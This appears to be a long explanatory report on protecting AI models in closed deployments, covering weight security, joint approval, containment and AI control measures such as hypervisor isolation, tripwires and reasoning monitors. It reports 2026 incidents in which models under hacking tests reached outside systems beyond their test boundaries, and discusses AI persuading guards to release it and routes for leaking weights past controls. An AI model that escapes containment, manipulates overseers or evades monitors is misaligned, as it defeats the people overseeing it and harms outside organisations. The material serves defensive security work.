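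It is less clear whether the government has appealed Lin's final judgment. Its 60 days to do so ran out in late October, and its earlier appeal against her temporary order had been on hold since April, according to Lee, Ramsden and Baptista's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the September ruling, reports no further action in California.

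The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael publicly restated the Pentagon's position that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk after a ruling in the company's favour. This is consistent with Lin's judgment, which set aside only one of the two designations. Her order also leaves the Department free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

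### What a supplier gives up

A supplier that cannot access a model after handing it over cannot enforce its rules on how the model is used. Anthropic's two limits bound the Department only by contract. If an official had tried to use Claude Gov for mass surveillance, only the model's own training could have stopped him, and Anthropic would not have known unless someone told it.

Something like this seems to have happened in the operation that Anthropic questioned. Michael said an Anthropic executive had raised it with a software company that supports the Department's operations. Based on media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, RedState identifies the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Given what the order says about prompts and risk scores, Anthropic must have heard about the operation from people or the press, not from Claude.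 Amodei later confirmed to the Department that the company did not object to that use.

Contract terms can give a supplier a say even without access. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit. He described this as an approval role in the chain of operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought such a role beyond the usage policy. The software would have run whether or not anyone called, so a duty to call would have slowed down only an official who respected the contract.

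Repairs are also harder. If Claude Gov has a fault, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the faulty version stays in use until the tests are complete and the Department approves the new one. In the meantime, the operator can limit the damage by withdrawing a tool or changing the system prompt. But Anthropic may not know about the fault, because the prompts that exposed it never leave the Department's systems. A customer can keep the supplier partly informed, without restoring its access, by sending it fault reports with anything secret removed. Because the customer chooses what to report, this works better for repairs than for catching the customer's own misuse.

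OpenAI appears to have chosen differently, since its Pentagon agreement, according to Outlook Business, leaves it in control of its own safety software. That control could let OpenAI notice and respond to misuse, depending on what its staff can see. It would also revive part of the Department's original objection to Anthropic, because a supplier that can change safety software on a running system can make the model refuse more requests.

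How much access OpenAI still has to the model is unclear from the public description. "Control" could mean that OpenAI can change the software whenever it likes, or only that it designs the software and the Department installs it. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that *The Information* published, but he was describing a rival on the day it announced its deal, so his remark is weak evidence either way.

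### Guarding weights in the customer's building

A supplier can also have too little access to its model when the weights are secret and the machine belongs to the customer. The customer's administrators then control the hardware that holds the supplier's most valuable property. A contract may forbid copying, but the supplier can't see whether anyone obeys it.

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights on a disk or a network, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator who can read the machine's memory can then take them. Confidential computing is a hardware defense against this. The processor runs selected software in a protected area and keeps other programs out, including the operating system and the administrator's own tools. It also encrypts what the protected area stores in main memory, with keys that never leave the chip.

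The supplier still needs evidence that the distant machine has such a protected area, with the right software in it. Remote attestation provides this evidence in a report that the chip signs.

1. The supplier encrypts the weights and delivers them, but keeps the decryption key on a key server.
2. The customer's machine starts the protected area. As the software loads, the processor computes a short fingerprint of it, which changes if anyone alters the software.
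3. The key server sends the machine a fresh random number. This prevents the customer from answering with an old report.
4. The chip puts the fingerprint and the random number into a report and signs it with a secret key that is unique to that chip. If a separate graphics processor will run the model, it signs a report of its own.
5. The key server checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates, and the fingerprints against a list of approved software.
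6. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can read.
7. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and passes them to the graphics processor over an encrypted connection.

Nvidia's Blackwell graphics processors support this when they run alongside a suitable Intel or AMD processor. Google uses them to offer its Gemini models on customers' own premises through Google Distributed Cloud. Nvidia says the protection prevents outsiders from reading the customer's prompts and prevents the customer from taking Google's model.

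Attestation shows which software started, but not whether that software has flaws, so a faulty program on the approved list will pass every check. It also does not prevent authorised users from asking questions and carrying away the answers. The customer loses some ability to inspect what runs on its own machine, which a classified site may refuse to accept. The supplier can reduce this problem by letting the customer examine the software beforehand, since the customer can then use the fingerprint to verify that the same software is running.

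The protection would shorten the list of people who can copy the weights at the invented company described earlier. Old disks and backups would contain only encrypted weights, so the eight technicians and two backup administrators could no longer get a usable copy. If the hardware worked as designed, the operators and platform administrators could not either. But the list would now include anyone who can approve software or release the key, and some of these people would work for the supplier.

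In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines defeated confidential computing protections on current processors. This matters more here than in a public cloud, because a customer who runs the model in its own building has physical access. Confidential computing is therefore a good defence against a remote intruder or an administrator who doesn't touch the hardware, but a weak one against a determined owner of the machine. The supplier would still need locks, cameras and seals on the hardware, and the customer would usually control them.

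The key server also gives the supplier a form of live access. If the machine needs a new key each time it restarts, the supplier can prevent the model from starting again by withholding the key. A supplier that protected its weights this way could no longer say, as Anthropic did, that it had no means of shutting its model down. On an air-gapped network, the customer would have to keep the key server on its own side of the gap. The supplier could then no longer withhold the key, but the key would be in the same building as the people it is meant to keep out.

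## Dividing privileges and requiring joint approval

A customer that must keep a decryption key in the same building as its administrators can still prevent any administrator from using the key alone. There are several ways to limit what one person or program can do, and their similar names make them easy to confuse.

Least privilege limits people to the access their tasks need, but an operator whose job includes replacing the model can still replace it with a harmful one. Privilege separation splits a program into parts with different powers, so that a flaw in one part does not give an attacker the powers of the rest. Separation of duties splits a job among people. One person might write a new system prompt while another puts it into service. Joint approval requires two or more authorised people to agree to the same action before it happens.

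Saltzer and Schroeder's term "separation of privilege" is easily confused with "privilege separation". The first means what this field now calls joint approval or dual authorisation. Programmers use the second for splitting a program into parts with different privileges.

### Splitting OpenSSH in two

OpenSSH is free software for logging in to a computer over a network. The part that answers incoming connections used to keep the powers of the superuser, who can do anything on a Unix machine, for as long as a connection lasted. Someone who exploited a programming error in it could take over the whole machine, sometimes without logging in. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes a redesign.

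1. When someone connects, a process with superuser powers, called the monitor, starts another process that has no special powers and sees only an empty folder.
2. The unprivileged process handles all the network traffic, including everything a stranger sends.
3. When it needs something that requires privilege, such as checking a password, it asks the monitor. The monitor accepts only a short list of requests, which changes as the login proceeds, and shuts down if it receives any other.
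4. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new process that has the rights of that user and no others.

The unprivileged process can request a signature made with the machine's secret key, but the monitor never releases the key itself.

After the redesign, 32.3% of OpenSSH's roughly 26,000 lines of code still ran with privilege. Provos and colleagues estimated from this that two-thirds of newly found errors would give an attacker no extra powers. The estimate assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code, which is only a rough guess. They also reviewed five known flaws, which is better evidence, and the new design would have contained all five. One was in an outside library, so auditing OpenSSH's own code could not have found it.

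In 2024 the security company Qualys disclosed a serious flaw in the remaining third of the code, which keeps its privileges, and the split offered no protection against it. An attacker who controls the unprivileged process can also send the monitor malformed requests, use up the machine's resources or open connections to other computers.

For the redesign, Provos and colleagues changed only about 2% of the existing lines of code and added about 3,000 new ones. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference smaller than the measurement error. An OpenSSH documentation file now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

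### The same split on a model server

In the simplest model server, one process accepts requests, holds the weights, uses passwords to call tools and writes the log. An error in any part of it could expose everything the process can access. The table shows one way to divide such a server. Tokens are the numbered pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Part | What it holds | What it accepts | Who may change it |
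|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | Users' sessions | Anything a user sends | A developer, after a colleague's review |
| Model process | The weights, in memory | Tokens from the front end | Two platform administrators together |
| Tool broker | Tool credentials | A tool request and the user's identity | An operator, with approval from the owner of the data |
| Log writer | The log | New entries only | An audit team that runs nothing else |

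The front end can request the next token from the model process but not the weights, just as OpenSSH's unprivileged process can request a signature but not the key. The broker checks the user's rights before it calls a tool, which keeps authorisation out of the model.

The comparison with OpenSSH is imperfect because a login needs the secret key only occasionally, while a model needs its weights for every token. The process that holds the weights therefore does most of the computation, and it depends on the large body of software that drives the graphics processors. Even if an owner keeps that process's own code short, the total code with access to the weights will probably be much larger than OpenSSH's monitor.

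The last column of the table matters as much as the others. Anyone who can rewrite the model process without a second person's approval can add a request that returns the weights. If one platform administrator can change all four parts, the split still helps against an outsider who exploits a flaw, but it does not restrain that administrator.

### What a second approval is worth

Suppose any one of 20 people can approve the copying of a model's weights, and each has a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in a given year, independently of the others. By the formula for a single insider, the chance that at least one turns malicious that year, and so could approve a theft alone, is 1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.98%.

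If copying needs two approvals, at least two of the 20 people have to be malicious. The chance that exactly one is malicious is 20 × 0.001 × 0.999<sup>19</sup>, or about 1.96%. Subtracting this from the chance of at least one leaves about 0.019%, roughly a hundredth of the original risk. The true figure might be lower, because two malicious people would have to find each other, and approaching the wrong colleague is dangerous.

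However, some events defeat both approvals at once, such as a flaw in the approval software or a story that deceives two honest people. RAND (2024) points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a recruiter can hide who they work for and fit the story to an employee's beliefs. Suppose the annual chance of such a common cause is 0.2%, and the annual chance that both approvals fail independently is 0.019%. The total risk is then 1 − (1 − 0.00019) × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.22%, and the common cause accounts for about nine-tenths of it.

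The risk with two approvals, 0.22%, is still only a ninth of the risk with one. But a third approval would reduce it only to 0.20%, while halving the chance of the common cause would reduce it to 0.12%. Once an owner has two approvers, it should usually focus on making them independent of each other.

The 0.2% is invented, but carelessness alone could produce a similar figure. Suppose one of the 20 is malicious, and the colleague who receives the request has a one-in-ten chance of approving it without reading it. A tenth of 1.96% is about 0.2%. If the malicious person can instead ask all 19 colleagues in turn until somebody agrees, the chance of success rises from 10% to 86%, and most of the benefit of the second approval disappears. The approval system should therefore choose the approver at random and report any refusal to someone who will investigate it.

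Correlation between people also raises the risk more when an attack needs two insiders than when it needs only one. If the 20 people's chances of being malicious rise together in one year out of ten, as in the earlier example of job cuts, the average chance that at least one is malicious hardly changes, but the average chance that at least two are rises from 0.019% to 0.058%.

All this assumes that nobody can copy the weights without approval. After the help desk lost its route to the weights, 17 people at the invented company could still copy them. If the company then required joint approval only for its four operators' copying command, each of the other 13 could still copy the weights from the servers, backups or old disks without a second person.

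### Splitting a key among several people

An ordinary approval tool checks that two people have agreed and then uses a key it already holds. Whoever controls the tool may be able to use the key without asking anyone. Threshold secret sharing avoids this by dividing the key into n shares. Any k shares can rebuild the key, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the best-known method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979).

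In this small example, any two of three people can rebuild a secret. The secret is 7, and each sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. The owner picks a random number, say 3, and adds it to the secret once for Ann's share, twice for Bo's and three times for Cy's.

- Ann gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Bo gets 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2.
- Cy gets 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.

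To rebuild the secret, Ann and Bo subtract her share from his, which gives 2 − 10 = −8, or 3 when counting in elevens. They then subtract 3 from Ann's 10 to get the secret, 7. Ann learns nothing from her share alone, because every secret from 0 to 10 is equally consistent with it. For instance, a secret of 4 would have given her the same 10 if the random number had been 6.

The shares in this example lie on a straight line, which any two points determine. For a larger k, the owner uses a polynomial of degree k − 1, which any k points determine. A real key is also much larger than 7.

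The choice of k and n affects both security and convenience. The table assumes that each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable when needed and a 0.1% chance of being malicious in a given year, all independently.

| Shares needed | Chance that enough holders are reachable | Chance that enough are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.0003% |
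| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.000001% |
| 2 of 20 | over 99.99% | 0.019% |

Requiring three of five approvers does better than requiring two of three on both measures. The last row shows the drawback of a large group of approvers, since 20 people form 190 possible pairs and three people form only three. The right-hand column leaves out common causes, whose contribution would in practice be much larger than most of these numbers.

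Secret sharing protects a key only while it is split into shares. The machine that combines the shares briefly holds the whole key, so an administrator who controls that machine could keep a copy. Owners can reduce this risk by combining the shares inside a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without releasing it.

### What the standards ask for

NIST's SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, has separate entries for separation of duties (AC-5) and least privilege (AC-6). AC-5 requires an organisation to identify which duties must be split between different people and set access rights to match. It advises that staff who manage access should not also manage the audit records. AC-6 applies to programs acting for users as well as to the users themselves.

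NIST's dual authorisation control (AC-3(2)) requires two people to approve whichever commands the organisation chooses. NIST suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder, and it tells organisations to consider the risk of delay when public safety requires an immediate response. An organisation could comply by listing one unimportant command and leaving out the export of model weights, so an outsider needs to see the list before being reassured by compliance.

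RAND is more specific. It interviewed security and AI experts and defined five security levels according to the attackers that a system should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the access measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, tracking of every copy, logs that nobody can edit |
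| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer authorised people, approval by several of them, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level groups | Isolated storage, specialised hardware at every external interface, occasional integrity tests of staff |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, no way to recover lost keys |

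RAND recommends centralising the weights on a few monitored systems from SL2 upward, because protecting the main copy is pointless if a forgotten copy sits on an ordinary server. The same applies across organisations. If a developer protects its weights at SL3 and a customer protects its copy at SL2, a thief would do better to target the customer.

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 adds them to the threat model, and one of its central measures is reducing the number of people with access to the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to reduce that number, and some insisted on the low tens. Part of the disagreement is resolved if researchers can work through an interface that never gives them the weights, because they then don't count toward the limit.

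The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed proposals that are not based on a record of tested systems. They also concern only weights, but a later RAND report extends the framework to techniques and design knowledge, which are harder to centralise because they are spread across documents, messages and people's memories.

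*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) begins to turn SL5, the highest security level, into detailed requirements. The March 2026 draft comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Staff at the lowest level are rescreened every 18 months, and those at the highest every 13 months. Only people at the highest level, called custodians, may enter the secure zones unescorted, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one level down, needs a custodian as an escort. Paired interlocking doors at the entrances stop one person from following another in. At the invented company, the two-person rule would prevent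 any of the eight technicians from removing a disk alone.

Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must authorise any operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want cryptography or an approval system to enforce this rule, and splitting a key is one way to do it. The weights stay in separate enclaves that run only tested and signed code, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside them. This setup resembles the small model process described above, but has a much stricter rule about who can change it.

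Thiergart and colleagues also warn that someone could get data out by combining operations that are individually harmless and authorised. Joint approval has the same weakness, because two people who check each request separately may never see what ten requests achieve together. An approver should at least see the requester's recent history.

The draft also guards against some common-cause failures by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between facilities, so that one manufacturer's flaw does not defeat both. By the same principle, it would be better for approvers to have different managers and use different kinds of device.

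The draft has weaknesses that its authors acknowledge. Private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as governments can, and a company's own security chief would certify its buildings. This first version also has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI models, although it treats them as a kind of insider. Two-person rules also increase the number of people with access. Keeping two custodians in a room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which requires at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, without allowing for holidays.

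### What developers say they do

When Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, it announced that two people had to authorise access to its model weights. OpenAI described a similar arrangement in 2024, in which access to sensitive resources such as weights needed several approvals and expired after a set time. Carlucci and colleagues assume that a typical developer has multi-party access controls and hardware security keys, among other measures, but they caution that not every company has them all.

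In these statements, the companies state their rules but omit much that an outsider would need to judge them, including how many people can approve, how often anyone refuses, and who administers the approval tool. Anthropic later admitted that ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders, so a company can have a two-person rule without claiming to stop a capable member of staff.

In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much lower and perhaps a few starting on SL4. She also said some researchers still kept weights on laptops, which RAND's SL2 forbids. Her estimate was informal and is well over a year old. The Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says current best practice does not reach SL5. Thiergart helps lead that task force, so the two statements are not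 independent.

### How divided control breaks down

People usually want exceptions to joint approval for emergencies, such as when a server fails at night and the other approver is asleep. But a permanent emergency password lets one person bypass the rule at any time. One solution is to let a single operator shut the model down or disconnect a tool, but still require two people to restart the model with changed settings or export its weights. If an emergency account has to exist, its use should alert several people at once, and its password should change afterwards.

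RAND's SL5 measures go further and allow no way to recover a lost key. An owner can accept this for weights if the supplier can deliver them again, but it would be reckless for logs and users' files, which may exist nowhere else.

Approval without reading is harder to prevent. An approver who sees 50 routine requests a day will learn to click "yes", and will probably do the same with a dangerous one. The best remedy is to require approval only for actions that matter and to show the approver exactly what will change. The owner can also occasionally insert a fake request that should be refused and see who approves it. This gives a measured rate of carelessness to replace the one in ten assumed above.

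Privilege creep can undo separation of duties without anyone noticing. If an auditor covers for an operator during a holiday and keeps the operator's permissions afterwards, one person can both change the system and review the record of the change. Temporary access should end on a fixed date, and the login system should block combinations of roles that the owner has declared incompatible.

The approval tool has its own administrators, and anyone who can add approvers, reset their passwords or edit the tool can supply both approvals. At the invented company, the three platform administrators run the login system, so each could do this alone unless the approvers used something outside that system, such as shares of a key. Changes to the list of approvers should also need joint approval, and the record of those changes should go to people who do not work for the administrators.

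The most common objection is lost productivity, which is a serious concern for a developer. Thiergart argued that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would be too burdensome for AI companies. But staff at a closed deployment need to touch the weights less often than staff at a research laboratory. They install a model, run it for months and then replace it. Getting two signatures for each replacement would take a few hours a year. Applying the same rule to every small change in the system prompt could become a nuisance, so the owner might ask for a colleague's review of those changes and reserve formal joint approval for the weights, the credentials and the logs.

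### The NSA after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to introduce several of these controls at once. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, took a very large number of classified documents from its networks and gave many of them to journalists. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, said it would introduce a two-person rule for administrators. In August 2013 he also announced a plan to cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90%, mainly through automation.

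If each administrator has a 0.1% chance of doing harm in a year, cutting their number from 1,000 to 100 would lower the yearly chance that at least one does harm from 63% to 9.5%. Replacing administrators with programs reduces this benefit somewhat, because anyone who can edit the programs gains their powers.

The case also shows how a single person might get past a two-person rule. According to an NSA memorandum to Congress in February 2014, Snowden had obtained a colleague's password. He has denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords. If a system identifies approvers by password alone, one person with two passwords can give both approvals. A hardware key for each approver makes this harder.

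The US Defense Department's inspector general reviewed the NSA's reforms in an August 2016 report, released in redacted form in 2017. The NSA had introduced two-person access controls for its data centres and machine rooms, but it had not consistently locked the server racks inside them. It had not extended its stronger login checks to every high-risk user or fully deployed the technology for monitoring privileged users. The inspector general concluded that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access, or the number authorised to transfer data.

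The review shows how slowly a plan for two-person rules can proceed, even at an organisation with a large budget and a recent disaster to motivate it. It does not show that such rules fail, because the agency had only partly carried out its plan. The FBI arrested Harold Martin, another former NSA contractor, in August 2016. He had been taking classified material home for about two decades, and officials said he had continued after Snowden's disclosures.

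The inspector general also found that officials could not say how many privileged users there had been at the start, because they no longer had the spreadsheet that listed them. An owner who plans to reduce access should therefore first count the people who have it and keep the count somewhere safe.

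## Containment: limiting what the system can send out

Containment has to limit egress, meaning any data that leaves the environment by network, storage medium, screen or person. Access control only limits who gets in, so an authorized user can still take data out. Edward Snowden was allowed to use the NSA's networks as a system administrator, and the harm came from the documents he took from them.

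Access control and containment depend on each other. If a closed model has a tool that sends email, it could send one user's files to a stranger, by mistake or because of planted text, even if every user is authorised. Containment is also weak without access control, because a network with no outgoing connections offers little protection if any administrator can quietly open one. An owner should therefore include the power to change the boundary in the reach graph, alongside the power to copy the weights.

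### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Unlike wrong results, a leak usually leaves no evidence, so the customer may never find out.

Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. His example is the bill, whose figures could encode something about the customer's data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For instance, a program can vary how busy it keeps the computer, and another program on the same machine can detect the changes. Other activity on the machine adds noise, which slows the leak but does not stop it. Later writers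 often count hidden uses of storage as covert channels too.

His first rule for preventing leaks is that a confined program must keep no information between uses. Forbidding the program to call any other program would then be enough, but this is impractical because nearly every program needs the operating system. He therefore proposed a weaker rule, transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined itself. The operating system has to be trusted, so its designers must find and block every channel through it.

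Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every covert channel, even in a moderately complex system. One reason, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, is that a covert channel is typically a side effect of software that works properly, so looking for bugs will not reveal it.

Lampson proposed masking legitimate and covert channels, which means that the customer decides in advance what the program may send through them. This is easy for a bill, because the vendor can publish its prices and the customer can calculate the amount. The operating system has to enforce the agreed behaviour on covert channels, perhaps by slowing the program down. Since this can take considerable resources, he suggested that a customer who can accept some leakage should limit its rate instead.

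Limiting the rate of a leak protects large secrets better than small ones. If an outsider can distinguish 16 different response times from a model, each answer can carry four hidden bits, so 64 answers are enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. At 1,000 answers a day, leaking a terabyte of model weights this way would take more than five million years.

Covert channels are rarely the first thing to fix, and closing them makes sense once the owner has dealt with the easier ways to get data out. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that a malicious user with a high clearance does not need a covert channel, because he can already read the data.

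### When the output is an answer

Every useful program needs a legitimate channel for its output, and that channel can also carry hidden information. Lampson thought that a strict format could limit the hidden information in a program's bill to a few bits or tens of bits. A language model's answer, however, can be any text. Masking, which requires the user to determine the output in advance, doesn't work on it because a user who could do that would not need to ask.

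Lampson pictured the receiver as an accomplice who collects the stolen data, but with an AI system, the receiver may be an honest user who acts on a misleading answer. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this possibility in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a paper on "oracle" AI, which affects the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because it might manipulate the people who question it.

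*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes the drastic remedy of allowing only a few yes/no questions and shuffling the answers before anyone sees them. Twenty such answers carry at most 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text. This leaves the system little room for persuasion, but it also makes the system of little use to a researcher studying how plutonium ages.

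The evidence on persuasion from that period is limited. Babcock and colleagues cite the AI box experiment, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. Some of the people playing the guard agreed to do so. The games were informal and had few participants, and countermeasures had hardly been studied, so the results show that release by persuasion is possible but not how likely it is.

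An owner can still limit what happens after someone reads an answer. If connecting a new tool requires two people, a model has to mislead both. Keeping personal details about the staff out of the model's reach also helps, since those details would make manipulation easier.

### Layers of containment

Babcock and colleagues divide containment into three grades by how burdensome it is and what it should withstand. Light containment, such as firewalls and virtual machines, is convenient enough for researchers to accept. Medium containment adds modest costs, such as special hardware or live supervision that the owner tests with drills. Heavy containment should hold even against a superintelligent system, but the burden would put a developer far behind competitors.

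They also found that critical flaws had been discovered in the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined. They proposed combining different kinds of protection so that one flaw would not defeat them all. They also proposed building a prototype from existing tools, but did not build it.

Denying network traffic by default is usually the containment layer that takes the least work. It applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults to outgoing connections, so a forgotten rule blocks a legitimate connection instead of allowing an unsafe one. Each exception needs checking against Lampson's transitivity rule, because a model that can contact an internal service may be able to use that service's connections.

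A one-way link, often called a data diode, enforces the direction of traffic in hardware. One side has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver, so no software setting can reverse the flow. A link into the system can deliver documents and updates without letting anything out. The sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it has to send extra data to allow for errors. The system's answers still need another way out unless the users are inside the boundary.

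Content-checking guards, like those on classified networks, work best on narrow formats. If a model may return only one of 16 fixed results, the choice of result carries at most four bits. A guard checking free text can look for security labels or known secret phrases, but it cannot recognise every harmless-looking sentence that has a prearranged meaning. An egress cap limits how much data can leave in a given time, whatever the data contains. Firewalls, diodes, guards and caps all exist today.

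Hardware isolation is meant to stop a model from tampering with the software that supervises it. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor, a supervising program that controls what another system can do on a machine. Ordinary hypervisors share processor cores with the systems they supervise, which creates covert channels. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate cores and memory. The model's cores have no wiring to the hypervisor's memory, and any request to use a disk, a network or a graphics processor goes through the hypervisor, which can record or refuse it. The hypervisor can also pause the model and inspect its memory.

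Guillotine would need new processors, and the paper reports no working version. Mickens and colleagues also leave open how to recognise misbehaviour, treating the detector as a separate component that someone else will supply. Even with a perfect version, someone would still have to decide which answers to allow.

Tripwires stop the system or raise an alarm when something suspicious happens. Babcock and colleagues distinguish technical tripwires, which might detect a program running where it should not, from semantic ones, which look for signs of danger in the content of a model's plans. In 2017 they thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires. Developers now do something similar by monitoring the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) requires this monitoring for training and tests in which its stronger models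 use tools. But the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision, so reasoning without warning signs is only weak evidence of safety. Frequent false alarms also weaken a tripwire, because staff may start to ignore it or switch it off.

Shutdown is the last layer. Mickens and colleagues would give a Guillotine machine six levels of isolation:

1. Standard operation, with every input and output under the hypervisor's control.
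2. Probation, with tighter limits or extra logging.
3. No inputs or outputs, although the hypervisor can still examine the model.
4. Power off, with every cable disconnected.
5. As before, but with the cables damaged so that someone has to replace them.
6. Destruction of the machines and the equipment around them.

Seven administrators would control these levels, with five needed to loosen the restrictions but only three to tighten them. A model would therefore need to corrupt five administrators to gain more freedom or to stop the rest from restricting it. If each administrator has a 10% chance of being unreachable, at least five are available 97.4% of the time and at least three 99.98% of the time. The machine would also shut down automatically if it lost contact with the administrators' console.

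The voting rule sets the same threshold for every tightening of containment, so three administrators could order the destruction of a data centre. A higher threshold for the two levels that cause permanent damage would keep the bias towards safety and make sabotage harder.

### What an egress cap protects

A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second, an ordinary speed for an office network, and 93 days at one megabit a second.

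People read much more slowly than either. Suppose each of the 60 users at the invented company reads 20,000 words of answers a day, at an average of 6 bytes a word. Together they receive 7.2 megabytes a day, and at that rate sending out the weights would take about 380 years. If the owner set the daily cap at ten times normal use to allow for busy days, it would still take 38 years.

These figures depend on what counts as an answer. If each user also downloads 5 megabytes of charts a day, the total rises to about 307 megabytes and the time falls to about nine years. A thief could also shrink the weights to a quarter of their size by storing them less precisely, which would make the model somewhat worse. Someone might also train a different model to imitate the answers, since 7.2 megabytes a day is 1.2 million words. An egress cap would not prevent this, though the imitation would probably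 be much weaker than the original.

The cap has to apply to the total sent through all network exits, or a thief can get around it by using several at once. The cap does not replace strict control of drives.

A cap also gives people time to respond. Under OpenAI's new rules for its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that time, a system sending one gigabit a second can send out 225 gigabytes, nearly a quarter of the terabyte, while one capped at one megabit a second can send out only 225 megabytes.

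None of this protects a short secret. A password or the central idea of a research project fits in one answer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the RAND report mentioned earlier, calls knowledge of AI techniques and design "algorithmic insights". Some of the most important insights are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Unlike weights, they have no natural "size defense", as the report puts it.

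Other insights are complicated, but even these are small enough to send over a network quickly. A training system might take 50,000 lines of code. At 40 bytes a line, that is 2 megabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send at one megabit per second.

A stolen insight can do lasting damage because the thief can use it in successive models. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But a thief needs computing power, data and engineers to use an insight, whereas stolen weights are ready to run.

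Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain insights. The main defence they recommend is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold all of it. In a closed deployment, withholding files from the model according to who is asking, as described earlier, serves the same purpose. The paper's threat ratings draw on only 20 experts, so the precise rankings deserve less confidence than the general point about size.

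### Test environments that failed to contain their models

In 2026 several developers disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests of their hacking ability in supposedly closed environments. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its test records, as described earlier, and Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

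Anthropic's incidents involved test environments from an outside company, Irregular, which also ran tests for Meta and Google. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* includes Meta's statement. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes a press report of Google's confirmation.

| Tests | Claimed boundary | What the models reached | Who noticed, and after how long |
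|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal | A "highly isolated" environment, with network access only for installing software packages | The internet, OpenAI's research systems, dozens of Hugging Face servers, accounts on four other services | Hugging Face, within five days of the intrusion. An OpenAI alert led to the discovery 54 days after the first unintended internet access |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | No internet access | Systems of three organisations, including a production database | Anthropic, in a search of old records, about three months after the earliest of the three |
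| Meta, with Irregular | No internet access | At least one outside service | Unclear |
| Google, with Irregular | A simulated target | Systems of three companies, in May | Unclear |

The table leaves out the fourth Anthropic incident described earlier. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in the table's second row, and neither had noticed anything.

The cases involving Irregular are not independent. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to the same fault in a single test scenario, in which an invented company happened to share its name with a real website. It is unclear how this explanation fits with Google's model having reached three companies. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also compromised an outside organisation in one of Irregular's tests. Counting each developer's disclosure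 as a separate failure would exaggerate how often boundaries fail, but the cases show how one supplier's mistake can affect many customers.

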